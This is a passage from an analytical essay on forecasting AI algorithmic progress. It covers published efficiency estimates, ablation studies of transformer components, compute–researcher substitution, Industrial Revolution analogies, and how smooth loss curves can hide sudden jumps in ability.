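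The two results came too close together for either team to have copied the other's paper. They suggest that several capable teams could find a workable method once they knew one existed, and that a fairly simple method was enough. But the three companies' models were not independent discoveries, because OpenAI had shown its competitors that large gains were possible and roughly where to look, much as Goodyear's rubber did for Hancock. The four months therefore measure how quickly others could follow, and they would probably have taken longer without OpenAI's example.

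Some evidence suggests that, without OpenAI, another lab would have made the advance behind o1 before very long. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published a paper on training a model for mathematics by reinforcement learning. The method raised the model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. A forecaster who read the paper would have known that a serious attempt was under way outside OpenAI, but could have inferred little from a five-point gain about the size of the next one. When DeepSeek later applied reinforcement learning to a much stronger model, in an experiment it described alongside R1, the score on an American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

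## How far algorithmic progress depends on ideas and how far on computing power

DeepSeek's two experiments with reinforcement learning suggest that the same idea can help one model little and a stronger one a great deal. Although anyone can copy a public algorithm for almost nothing, researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work, and some ideas help only in very large training runs. Part of algorithmic progress may therefore depend on how much computing power companies plan to use, and a forecaster could estimate that part in advance.

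### Reading progress from a scaling curve

Researchers usually track a language model's training by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Loss falls along a fairly regular curve as training compute rises:

loss = E + A ÷ Cᵅ

C is training compute. E is the loss that no model can get below, because language is partly unpredictable. A and α depend on the training method, and a larger α means that loss falls towards E faster as compute grows.

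Suppose last year's method needs 3 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a loss of 3.0, and this year's needs 10²⁰. This is a threefold gain in efficiency. A developer can use it to save two-thirds of the compute, or to train a better model with the same compute as before. If α is 0.1, tripling the compute lowers the part of the loss above the floor by about 10 per cent, and switching to the new method without adding compute lowers it by the same amount. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given loss halves about every seven and a half months.

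If both methods have the same α and the same floor, the new one needs a third as much compute as the old one at every level of loss. If the new method has a larger α, its advantage grows with compute, and the threefold figure is correct at only one level of loss.

### Why estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year

Real records rarely allow such a clean comparison, because newer models are usually larger as well as better designed. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of size and design by fitting a scaling curve, with added terms for publication date, to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain in efficiency of about 2.7 times a year, which other researchers usually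 round to 3.

The trend estimated in "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient in their use of training compute from 2014 to 2023, but the paper found no direct example in its data of a gain even half that large. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. The paper attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to this growth and the rest to algorithms.

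Researchers at Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, and at Google DeepMind used benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained the four models in each family by the same recipe at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

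Taken separately, the three families gave estimates of 5×, 4× and 20× a year, with a full uncertainty range of 1× to 50×. The family with the lowest k gave the highest estimate because, when extra compute adds little, the formula attributes more of the observed progress to better algorithms. The answer therefore depends heavily on how twelve models responded to compute.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute others need to match an existing result falls. For each of a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach that level. Between 2023 and 2025 this minimum fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level, and by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average. The author's estimate for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80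 per cent range of 2 to 200.

Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers can train small models on the output of larger ones. The method can also overstate the rate of algorithmic progress. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the capability levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suggested that the results depended on Grok 3 and one Llama model. The author removed both and still estimated progress at 16× and 44× a year, so the critic withdrew that claim. But the estimates for individual levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, which is a good reason to distrust any precise figure.

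| Study | Models | What became cheaper | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Reaching a given loss | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Up to 2025 | Reaching a given capability at the frontier | About 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI (2025) | 2023–2025 | Matching a score that another model had reached | 16 to 60 times |

The MIRI figure is more useful for predicting how soon smaller developers will acquire an ability than how fast the best models will improve. All three estimates include the effect of better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured gain might come from data, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change the estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

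### Removing the innovations one at a time

None of these studies can show which innovations produced the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this by training a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replacing one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

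| What the component controls | Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| How each unit turns its input into an output | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| How the model keeps track of word order | Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | 1.44 times |
| How the network keeps its numbers in a stable range | Normalising before each layer instead of after | 1.87 times |
| How training software adjusts the weights | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 times |
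| How the size of those adjustments changes during training | Various schedules | Under 1.05 times |

No single change doubled efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the separate results would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the network most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted advantage of 21.7 times, but they measured only 7.9 times. They suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern model than it did alongside other old components. If so, testing components one at a time would overestimate their contributions.

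The estimates for three innovations that were hard to test on small models come from other research. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, gave a gain of about 2 times, better data up to 3 times, and better ways of splitting text into units about 1.6 times. The combined gain from all the innovations was about 76 times, far less than 22,000.

### Gains that grow with compute

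Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes whose value rises with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a scaling curve to each type. The curve's exponent, α, was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these values, halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about eighteen.

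The measured advantage rose from 7.9 times at a fairly high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolating the curves gave about 77 times at 2017 compute levels, and 352 times at 2023 levels for an early transformer without the later refinements to its components. That transformer had an α of 0.089, so the refinements hardly changed how its performance scaled.

The other change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team that trained a model called Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow equally. The two rules performed similarly at the scales Kaplan's team had tested, but at the compute levels of 2023 the Chinchilla rule was 3.7 times as efficient as Kaplan's. Later researchers attributed the Kaplan team's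 error partly to the small size of its models.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times by 2023. Because the gains multiply, they compared them by their logarithms. The move from LSTMs to transformers makes up 72 per cent of the total on that measure, and the two scale-dependent changes together make up 88 per cent. The earlier estimate of 22,000 times is 6.5 times as large. Bias in the earlier method may explain some of the difference, as they cite an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that it may have inflated the result about tenfold.

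The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from very small models to training runs of about 10²² operations. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two α's 25 per cent smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed where they had good measurements, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two algorithmic changes still accounted for most of the gain. Researchers have also spent far more effort on scaling transformers than on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The historical record can't settle the matter, because formulas in which α changes over time fitted the data of Ho and colleagues about as well as their preferred formula, in which α is constant.

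The size of the transformer's jump ahead of the trend therefore depends on scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated its average advantage as 7.2-fold, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate. The 77-fold estimate would make it more than four years. Both are well below the ten years that AI Impacts calls a substantial discontinuity.

If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, measured algorithmic progress can continue without any new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the design. The efficiency of its algorithms rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice the baseline when measured against an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who projects the 63 per cent figure forward may predict a stream of new ideas when only compute is growing.

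### Uneven progress in other algorithms

Progress in algorithms outside AI is also concentrated in a few large steps. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They considered only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and counted an improvement only if it changed how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Nearly half of the families hardly improved, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, usually because someone turned a method that was too slow to be practical into a practical one.

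The gains again depended on scale. For problems with a thousand items, 18 per cent of algorithm families improved faster than computer hardware. The share was 30 per cent for a million items and 43 per cent for a billion. Replacing a method that takes n² steps for n items with one that takes n cuts the number of steps by a factor of a thousand for a thousand items and a million for a million. Anyone can calculate the size of such an advance before it happens, and in some families mathematicians can prove that no further advance of this kind is possible.

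The date of an improvement is much harder to predict. On average, algorithm families had 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. Between 1940 and 2019, a family whose best method took n² steps had about a 0.5 per cent chance per year of moving to one that took n steps. At that rate, the chance of the improvement arriving within twenty years is less than 10 per cent.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found smoother progress, usually in increments that formed a fairly regular curve over several years. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. The two studies probably disagree partly because Sherry and Thompson excluded the small refinements that would fill the gaps between large steps. Language models seem to have had many small refinements and one change of design that mattered more than all of them.

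### Testing ideas takes compute

Computing power may also affect how quickly people find new algorithms. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas, but that most take too much computing power to explore until hardware improves. It therefore predicted that algorithms that run in parallel would keep improving as quickly as before, because chips were still getting better at doing many calculations at once, even though they had stopped getting much faster at doing them one after another. The transformer's parallel design fits this prediction, but a single example is weak support.

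Small tests in AI research need little computing power. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors. But those experiments could only suggest what would happen at 2023 scale, and checking would have meant training an LSTM with a vast amount of compute. Developers face the same difficulty with new ideas. A method may look unimpressive in a small model but be very valuable in a large one, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even make small models worse. Researchers who can't run large tests would then discard the ideas that matter most.

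More or better researchers might partly make up for a shortage of compute by choosing experiments more carefully or learning to predict large-scale results from small runs. If they could extrapolate reliably from models a thousandth of the full size, they could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whether AI systems doing research could speed up their own improvement also depends partly on how far researchers can make up for limited compute.

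### Can researchers replace experiments?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. It is the percentage by which firms increase the compute they use per researcher when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the elasticity is above 1, each input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, progress requires both and is limited by the scarcer one.

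The difference becomes very large when only one input grows. In a standard formula that gives researchers and compute equal weight, if the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same, research output rises about thirtyfold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, output almost doubles, and no number of extra researchers can take it past double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In those years compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute as a number of operations, the elasticity was 2.58, which suggests that researchers can replace compute fairly easily.

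They then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Under this assumption, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

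The data are too poor to choose between these answers. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and many of the wages are estimated from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had only one reported figure for research compute, a third of what OpenAI spent on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This in effect fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Separately, the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small experiments can miss the most valuable changes, which is a reason to take the second assumption seriously.

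Later work has left the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves this limit out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case of a different limit, in which better algorithms improve a model only if the developer has enough training compute to use them. A sudden leap in algorithm quality would then have a limited effect until companies had accumulated more compute.

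### What planned compute can tell a forecaster

A company's plans for its next training run are a good guide to the gains from methods it already has. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute narrows the gap between a modern transformer's loss and its floor by about 19 per cent, without any new idea. Adding the transformer's growing advantage over older designs to this figure would count the same gain twice. Plans for research compute are a rougher guide to the small refinements, because they show how many tests a company can run but not how many will succeed.

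A design with a steeper curve requires a new idea, and planned compute doesn't reveal when someone will have that idea or what it will be. Once the idea exists, there may be some warning. A researcher who trains the new design at several small sizes can see its loss falling faster than usual and roughly estimate the design's value at full scale before anyone pays for a large run. The range from 485 to 36,000 shows how rough that estimate could be. Outsiders may not get even this warning, since a company can keep an innovation to itself, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out.

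Some ideas also need no larger training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used for initial training, though the models cost more to run. At the average rate Ho and colleagues found, this is more than two years of algorithmic progress. Most of the gain came after initial training, so a forecaster who watched only the size of planned training runs would have missed it.

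## Which explanations of the Industrial Revolution apply to algorithms

Better algorithms come from new ideas, but researchers also need computing power to test them and engineers to make them work. The Industrial Revolution depended on a similar mixture of invention, fuel and skill, and economic historians disagree about which was decisive. Nobody has proved any of their explanations, because there is only one first industrial takeoff to study. But each explanation describes a mechanism, and we can check whether the same mechanism operates in AI.

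### Expensive labour and scarce chips

The economic historian Robert Allen argued in 2009 that the Industrial Revolution was British because "it paid to invent it there". British wages were high for the time, capital was cheap and coal was very cheap, so labour-saving machines were worth more in Britain than elsewhere. Turning an idea into a working machine was expensive, so inventors would do it only if enough buyers stood to profit from the result.

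Crafts cites Allen's estimate that buying a spinning jenny in the 1770s brought a return of 38 per cent in England, 2.5 per cent in France and minus 5.2 per cent in India, but finds Allen's argument appealing rather than convincing so far. A jenny would have paid even at low French wages if it had cost as little in France as in England, so wages alone don't explain the gap. The jenny would also have been very profitable in Philadelphia. Its late arrival also shows that such an incentive is a poor guide to when an invention will appear.

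In AI, the expensive input is computing power. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, which made computing power scarcer for Chinese companies. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the rules by slowing the connections between them. DeepSeek's engineers rearranged the work so that the chips could keep calculating while data moved between them. They reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, roughly a tenth of what Meta had reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

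Slow connections seem to have influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but it is much less clear that scarcity made algorithms improve faster overall. Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of Epoch AI and later of the automation company Mechanize, pointed out in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that new algorithms and designs come more often from laboratories with many chips than from universities and small institutes with few.

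Allen's reasoning can explain this too. A method that halves the cost of training saves $500 million a year for a company that spends $1 billion a year on training, but only $5 million for one that spends $10 million. A chip shortage makes each chip more valuable, but the largest users still have the most to save, and they can afford more experiments.

The comparison with the jenny does not hold for adoption. French spinners had to buy the machine, so a poor return could keep it out of France. A published training method costs little to adopt, and companies will use it whether their chips are scarce or plentiful. Allen's explanation can therefore help a forecaster guess what researchers will try to economise on, but not when they will succeed or which countries will benefit.

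### Coal, land and the limits on computing power

Wrigley thought Britain used coal to escape the limits of land, which had led the classical economists to expect stagnation. A forest supplies only as much fuel each year as its trees can grow, but by mining coal, people could draw on a stock of energy that plants had built up over tens of millions of years.

Macfarlane quotes Wrigley's figure that making 10,000 tons of iron with wood meant felling 100,000 acres of trees. By the late 1830s Britain was making more than a million tons of iron a year. At Wrigley's rate, making that much with wood would have meant felling over ten million acres a year, almost a third of the area of England.

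Coal was in wide use long before the takeoff. By 1700 England and Wales produced about three million tons a year, or half a ton per person, and burned it to heat homes, boil salt and make glass, among other uses. Macfarlane infers that coal also freed land that would otherwise have been woodland, so the English could keep more horses. Wrigley considered abundant coal necessary for sustained growth. An observer in 1700 could have seen that Britain had abundant coal, but not when a takeoff would follow.

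The historian Kenneth Pomeranz put more weight on geographical luck. O'Brien quotes the question Pomeranz asked in 2000, "Why wasn't England the Yangzi Delta?" The delta was one of the richest parts of China, and Pomeranz argued that it had been about as advanced as England until quite late. But England had coal close to its workshops, while China's main coalfields were far from the delta. England could also import cotton and sugar from the Americas, which saved land at home. Crafts objects that incomes in north-west Europe were well ahead of those in Asia before the late eighteenth century, so coal and colonies can't explain the whole difference.

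Historians also disagree about the evidence on coal within Europe. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that European cities near coalfields grew faster, but only after 1750. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s and found that closeness to coal explained little of the difference between them. Both findings can be true, because boats carried coal to much of England and a county could use it without mining its own. Differences between counties are therefore a weak test of whether England as a whole could have industrialised without coal.

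Chips and electricity limit AI in a somewhat similar way. Besiroglu estimated in the same interview that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet. He thought perhaps three or four more were possible before data centres, power stations and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likewise expects AI to remain limited as long as compute, energy and data are scarce.

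A calculation of this kind can put a ceiling on the size of an advance, provided that nothing removes the limit it is based on, as coal removed the limit set by land. Anyone who calculates a ceiling from the available compute has to allow for algorithms that need less of it, and for the manufacture of more chips, though land could not be manufactured.

Pomeranz's geographical luck has no close counterpart in AI. A few companies, mostly in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, but they got there through investment and skill, not geology. Customers elsewhere can buy the chips or rent them over the internet, unless a government forbids it.

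### Skilled mechanics and AI engineers

Mokyr attributes Britain's lead to its useful knowledge and to the people who could apply it. Enlightenment thinkers encouraged people to experiment on practical problems and share the results widely. Craftsmen then turned those results into working machines. In *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, Mokyr argues that Britain had better engineers, instrument-makers and millwrights than any other country on the eve of the Industrial Revolution.

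Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) studied 759 of these mechanics and engineers in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*. They argue that such craftsmen made the many small improvements that turned the great inventions into productive and profitable machines. For example, a cleverly designed spinning machine was of little use to a mill owner if it kept breaking its thread.

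The best statistical support for this explanation comes from a comparison of English counties. Kelly and colleagues found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, while literacy, banks and coal explained little. In an earlier version of the study, they found the same pattern in the growth of textiles across 41 counties. Comparing counties gives historians many cases instead of one, though the counties shared a government, laws and markets.

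Allen's argument is compatible with low wages in the counties where England's new industries grew up, because he was comparing countries. England as a whole could still have had higher wages than France. The larger problem for Allen is that high wages do not always mean expensive labour. English labourers were better fed and stronger than French ones, so they did more work for their pay. Skilled artisans earned more in France, and thousands of British ones moved there after 1815. Cheap skilled labour may therefore have mattered as much as expensive manual labour.

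Mokyr is an author of all three studies of skill and has long argued for its importance, so independent tests would be valuable. Crafts accepts that skilled craftsmen mattered but finds their connection with the Enlightenment hard to establish. The craftsmen may have learned more from one another in factories and towns than from manuals and scientific societies.

Skill is the explanation that fits AI best. Patel observed in his interview that AI researchers do much more than invent new designs like the transformer. They also write the low-level programs that run calculations on chips, build the environments in which models practise tasks, and look for better ways to adjust the weights. DeepSeek's work on slow connections was of this kind. A forecaster who knows where the experienced engineers are can reasonably guess who will produce the next improvements and who could quickly copy them.

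Millwrights took years to train, and Britain valued them so highly that it banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824. If an AI system could do an engineer's work, a company could run as many copies as its computers allowed. Engineering skill would then no longer be scarce, and the number of engineers would become a poor predictor of progress just when progress was most likely to speed up.

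### Replacing land and replacing labour

A more recent explanation is that production came to depend less on land. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reports their finding that productivity growth rose from about 2 to about 5 per cent a decade with the Industrial Revolution. The rate more than doubled, but it was still only about half a per cent a year. Much of the faster growth in total output came from the fall in the importance of land.

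Because the amount of land is nearly fixed, a simple version of the calculation is

growth of output = productivity growth + (1 − a) × growth of labour and capital

where a is the weight of land in production. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that labour and capital both grow by 1.5 per cent a year, productivity by 0.2 per cent, and a is 0.5. Output then grows by 0.95 per cent a year, more slowly than the population, so people get poorer. Raising productivity growth to 0.5 per cent lifts output growth to 1.25 per cent. Lowering a to 0.2 lifts it to 1.4 per cent, even if inventors work no faster than before.

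Rents provide some of the historical evidence for the change. Population, wages and capital all rose considerably after 1750, which should have made land scarcer and much more expensive. But rents stayed fairly flat, which suggests that people had found ways to produce more without using more land. Coal burned for heat and cotton grown abroad are better explanations for the early decades than steam engines, which were too few to have had much effect before 1830. Later, Britain also imported much of its food.

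In the AI version of this argument, machines replace human labour. Suppose the number of workers is fixed and the stock of machines, including computers, grows by 10 per cent a year. This growth adds 4 per cent a year to output if labour has a weight of 0.6, and 9 per cent if that weight falls to 0.1. The arithmetic is the same as for land, but the replacement has not happened on that scale. Labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, and labour has a far wider variety of uses than land had.

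Substitution could go much further in AI research than in the whole economy. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to automate thinking before physical work. Researchers work on computers and leave behind documents and code that a model can learn from, while data about physical tasks is more expensive to collect. National wage statistics could therefore barely change while AI systems took over much of the work of improving algorithms. The share of research spending that goes to people would be a better early sign, but few outsiders can see it.

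### How algorithms differ from machines

The spinning jenny, like an algorithm, was an idea that any number of people could use at once. The Industrial Revolution is sometimes said to be a poor guide to algorithms because ideas can be shared this way, while only one person can burn a given lump of coal, but that doesn't distinguish algorithms from the jenny. The difference is that every spinner who wanted to use the jenny needed one built, which took wood, metal and a carpenter's time, while a company can send a new algorithm to all its computers in an afternoon.

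Software also makes it possible to copy the worker. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a developer could run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it had trained one, whereas manufacturing millions of robots would take years. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, and England's population grew by about 45 per cent between 1750 and 1800. A company can double its AI workforce without buying more chips if it halves the number of operations each copy needs.

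Knowledge also spreads faster in AI than it did in the Industrial Revolution. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke in 1709, but most British ironmasters switched to it only in the second half of the century. Reasoning models spread from OpenAI to two Chinese companies in about four months. With such short delays, it matters less which company or country makes a discovery first. A government that hears of an advance abroad would have much less time to react than France had with British cotton machinery.

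Experiments are also quicker in AI than they were with steam engines. Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and the first commercial engines began operating in 1776. An AI researcher can often test a change on a small model in a few days. But the largest training runs still take months, and the benefits of some ideas appear only in large models.

These differences all make algorithms spread and improve more quickly, but algorithms still need physical inputs. Every copy of an AI worker, and every experiment it runs, needs a share of a chip and some electricity. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is therefore least reliable for predicting how fast ideas spread, and more useful for judging what happens when one input becomes abundant and the others do not.

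### The horsepower comparison

Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Power did increase enormously, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and he thinks those changes may have mattered as much. He expects intelligence to be one part of a similarly broad transformation with AI. Ege Erdil, his co-founder at Mechanize, largely shares this view. Both expect economic growth to become explosive, but they think good reasoning alone won't bring it about.

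The early history of steam supports the comparison. Until about 1830, British industry got more of its power from water than from steam, so the early decades of the Industrial Revolution can't have depended mainly on steam engines.

In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that better reasoning helps people remove the other obstacles. Supply chains and business methods improve because somebody works out how to improve them. Intelligence differs from horsepower in this respect. A steam engine could pull a train, but people still had to design the railway, raise the money for it and draft the company's statutes. A sufficiently capable AI system could help with all of that. But building a railway takes much longer than planning one, and better reasoning can't eliminate physical delays such as waiting for concrete to set.

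*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a way to estimate how much this matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats technological progress as the product of cognitive effort, with weight γ, and physical factors such as laboratories, with weight 1 − γ. If the physical factors stay fixed, making progress ten times faster requires cognitive effort to increase by a factor of

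10^(1 ÷ 0.75γ)

The 0.75 allows for researchers partly duplicating one another's work. The factor would be about 22 if only thinking mattered (γ = 1) and nearly 28,000 if γ were 0.3. At 0.7, the value used in the calculation, it is about 80. AI copies might plausibly supply an 80-fold increase, so a moderate dependence on physical things would only delay the acceleration. But the formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates leave that in doubt.

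Patel replied more narrowly that improving AI software does not require new farms or railways, so the process could begin inside a few companies. Better software would let them run more AI researchers and use fewer resources on each experiment. Besiroglu called this a decent way to think about the problem, but said that discoveries get harder to find and that progress may still depend on more hardware.

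Patel also asked whether wartime history had any examples of a country expanding production without a key input, such as aluminium for bombers. Erdil answered that a manufacturer can build aircraft from a worse metal and accept that they burn more fuel, but an army with superb leaders and only a hundred soldiers would achieve little. Much of the disagreement is about whether chips can be substituted, like the aluminium, or can't, like the soldiers. Besiroglu noted that some AI companies give different research teams different amounts of compute, which could provide evidence, but he knew of no published results.

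The horsepower comparison is therefore a strong argument about the economy but a weaker one about algorithms. Economic growth requires changes in many industries at once, while software research has far fewer parts. If AI systems could do nearly all of them, compute would be the main remaining constraint. Besiroglu himself thought a rapid acceleration through software alone would be quite likely if AI matched human abilities as early as 2027, because AI could only have got there so soon through a great deal of software progress.

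### Why steam raised productivity so late

British industry had only about 165,000 horsepower of steam in use in 1830, six decades after Watt's patent. Crafts describes steam's contribution to productivity growth before then as trivial. Steam contributed most in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 per cent of workers, so rapid progress in those industries did little to raise average productivity across the economy.

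The engines caused part of the delay. Early low-pressure engines burned a lot of coal, and the more economical high-pressure engines became widespread only after 1850. Watt's engine showed that efficient steam power was possible, but many users needed a better engine before steam was worth buying. AI may get through this stage faster, because developers can replace a model within months.

The rest of the delay came from the time people needed to reorganise their work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) treats technical capability, commercial scale and changes in employment as separate stages. Its example is electric motors, which brought large gains only as firms redesigned their factories around them. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, also expects AI's full economic effect to take time. Faster algorithms would not necessarily speed up this reorganisation, since it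 depends on managers, workers and regulators.

Even Davidson and Hadshar, who consider very fast growth possible, expect physical industry to lag behind AI. They suggest that AI could first raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, and that robots might then double in number roughly every year. They get the tenfold figure by multiplying rough guesses about the gains from better workers, better-run firms and people moving into manual jobs.

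Economic statistics are therefore a late and unreliable sign of a jump in capability. An economist who judged steam by British productivity in 1820 would have wrongly dismissed it, and someone who saw Watt's engine in 1776 and expected national income to soar within ten years would also have been wrong. A forecast about algorithms needs evidence from models and research, while a forecast about economic growth also needs evidence of how quickly firms are changing.

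### Which explanations transfer

| Explanation of the Industrial Revolution | Counterpart in AI | Does it transfer? | What it can help to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive labour and cheap coal made machines worth inventing | Expensive or scarce chips encourage efficient algorithms | In part: the incentive is similar, but published methods spread everywhere | The form of improvements |
| Coal removed the limit set by land | Chips and electricity limit training | In part: people can make more chips, and algorithms can need fewer | A rough ceiling on size |
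| Coal and colonies happened to be within reach | No close counterpart | No | Little |
| Skilled mechanics made inventions work | Engineers make new methods work | Yes, until AI systems can do the engineering | Who will advance or catch up |
| Production came to depend less on land | Production or research comes to depend less on human labour | In part: the arithmetic is the same, but the economy has not yet changed in this way | Whether growth could speed up |
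| Steam took decades to raise productivity | Firms take time to reorganise around AI | Yes for the economy, no for algorithms | A delay between capability and growth |

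## Abilities that appear suddenly as models are trained and enlarged

Economic statistics lag far behind AI capability, so an early warning of a jump would have to come from the models themselves. Training loss is regular enough that developers can often predict it for a model they haven't trained yet, but they can't tell from the loss what the model will be able to do. Some abilities have been nearly absent through a long series of larger models and then appeared in the next one.

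### How a smooth loss can hide a jump

Loss is an average over every word a model has to predict, so it hardly changes when the model learns a skill that few of those words require. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. When the model learns to add, the probability it gives to the right answer rises from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. The loss on those words falls from about 5 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only about 0.00005, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

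If a model learns thousands of skills abruptly but at different times, its average loss can fall smoothly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to work out 16 binary digits, each of which depended on three digits in an earlier row. The overall loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply when the model learned the rule for a single digit. With thousands of rules instead of 16, the drops would probably blur into a smooth curve.

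The way researchers score a test can also make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every step is correct. If errors are independent, the chance of success is p⁵⁰. Raising p from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance of success from about 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. The table shows five imaginary models, in which each tenfold increase in training compute halves the chance of an error at each step.

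| Relative training compute | Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 95% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 98.75% | 53% |

On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably score zero, and the ability would seem to appear with the third or fourth. Someone who had recorded accuracy per step would have seen the error rate halve with each model and could have predicted the later scores.

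### The dispute over whether the jumps are real

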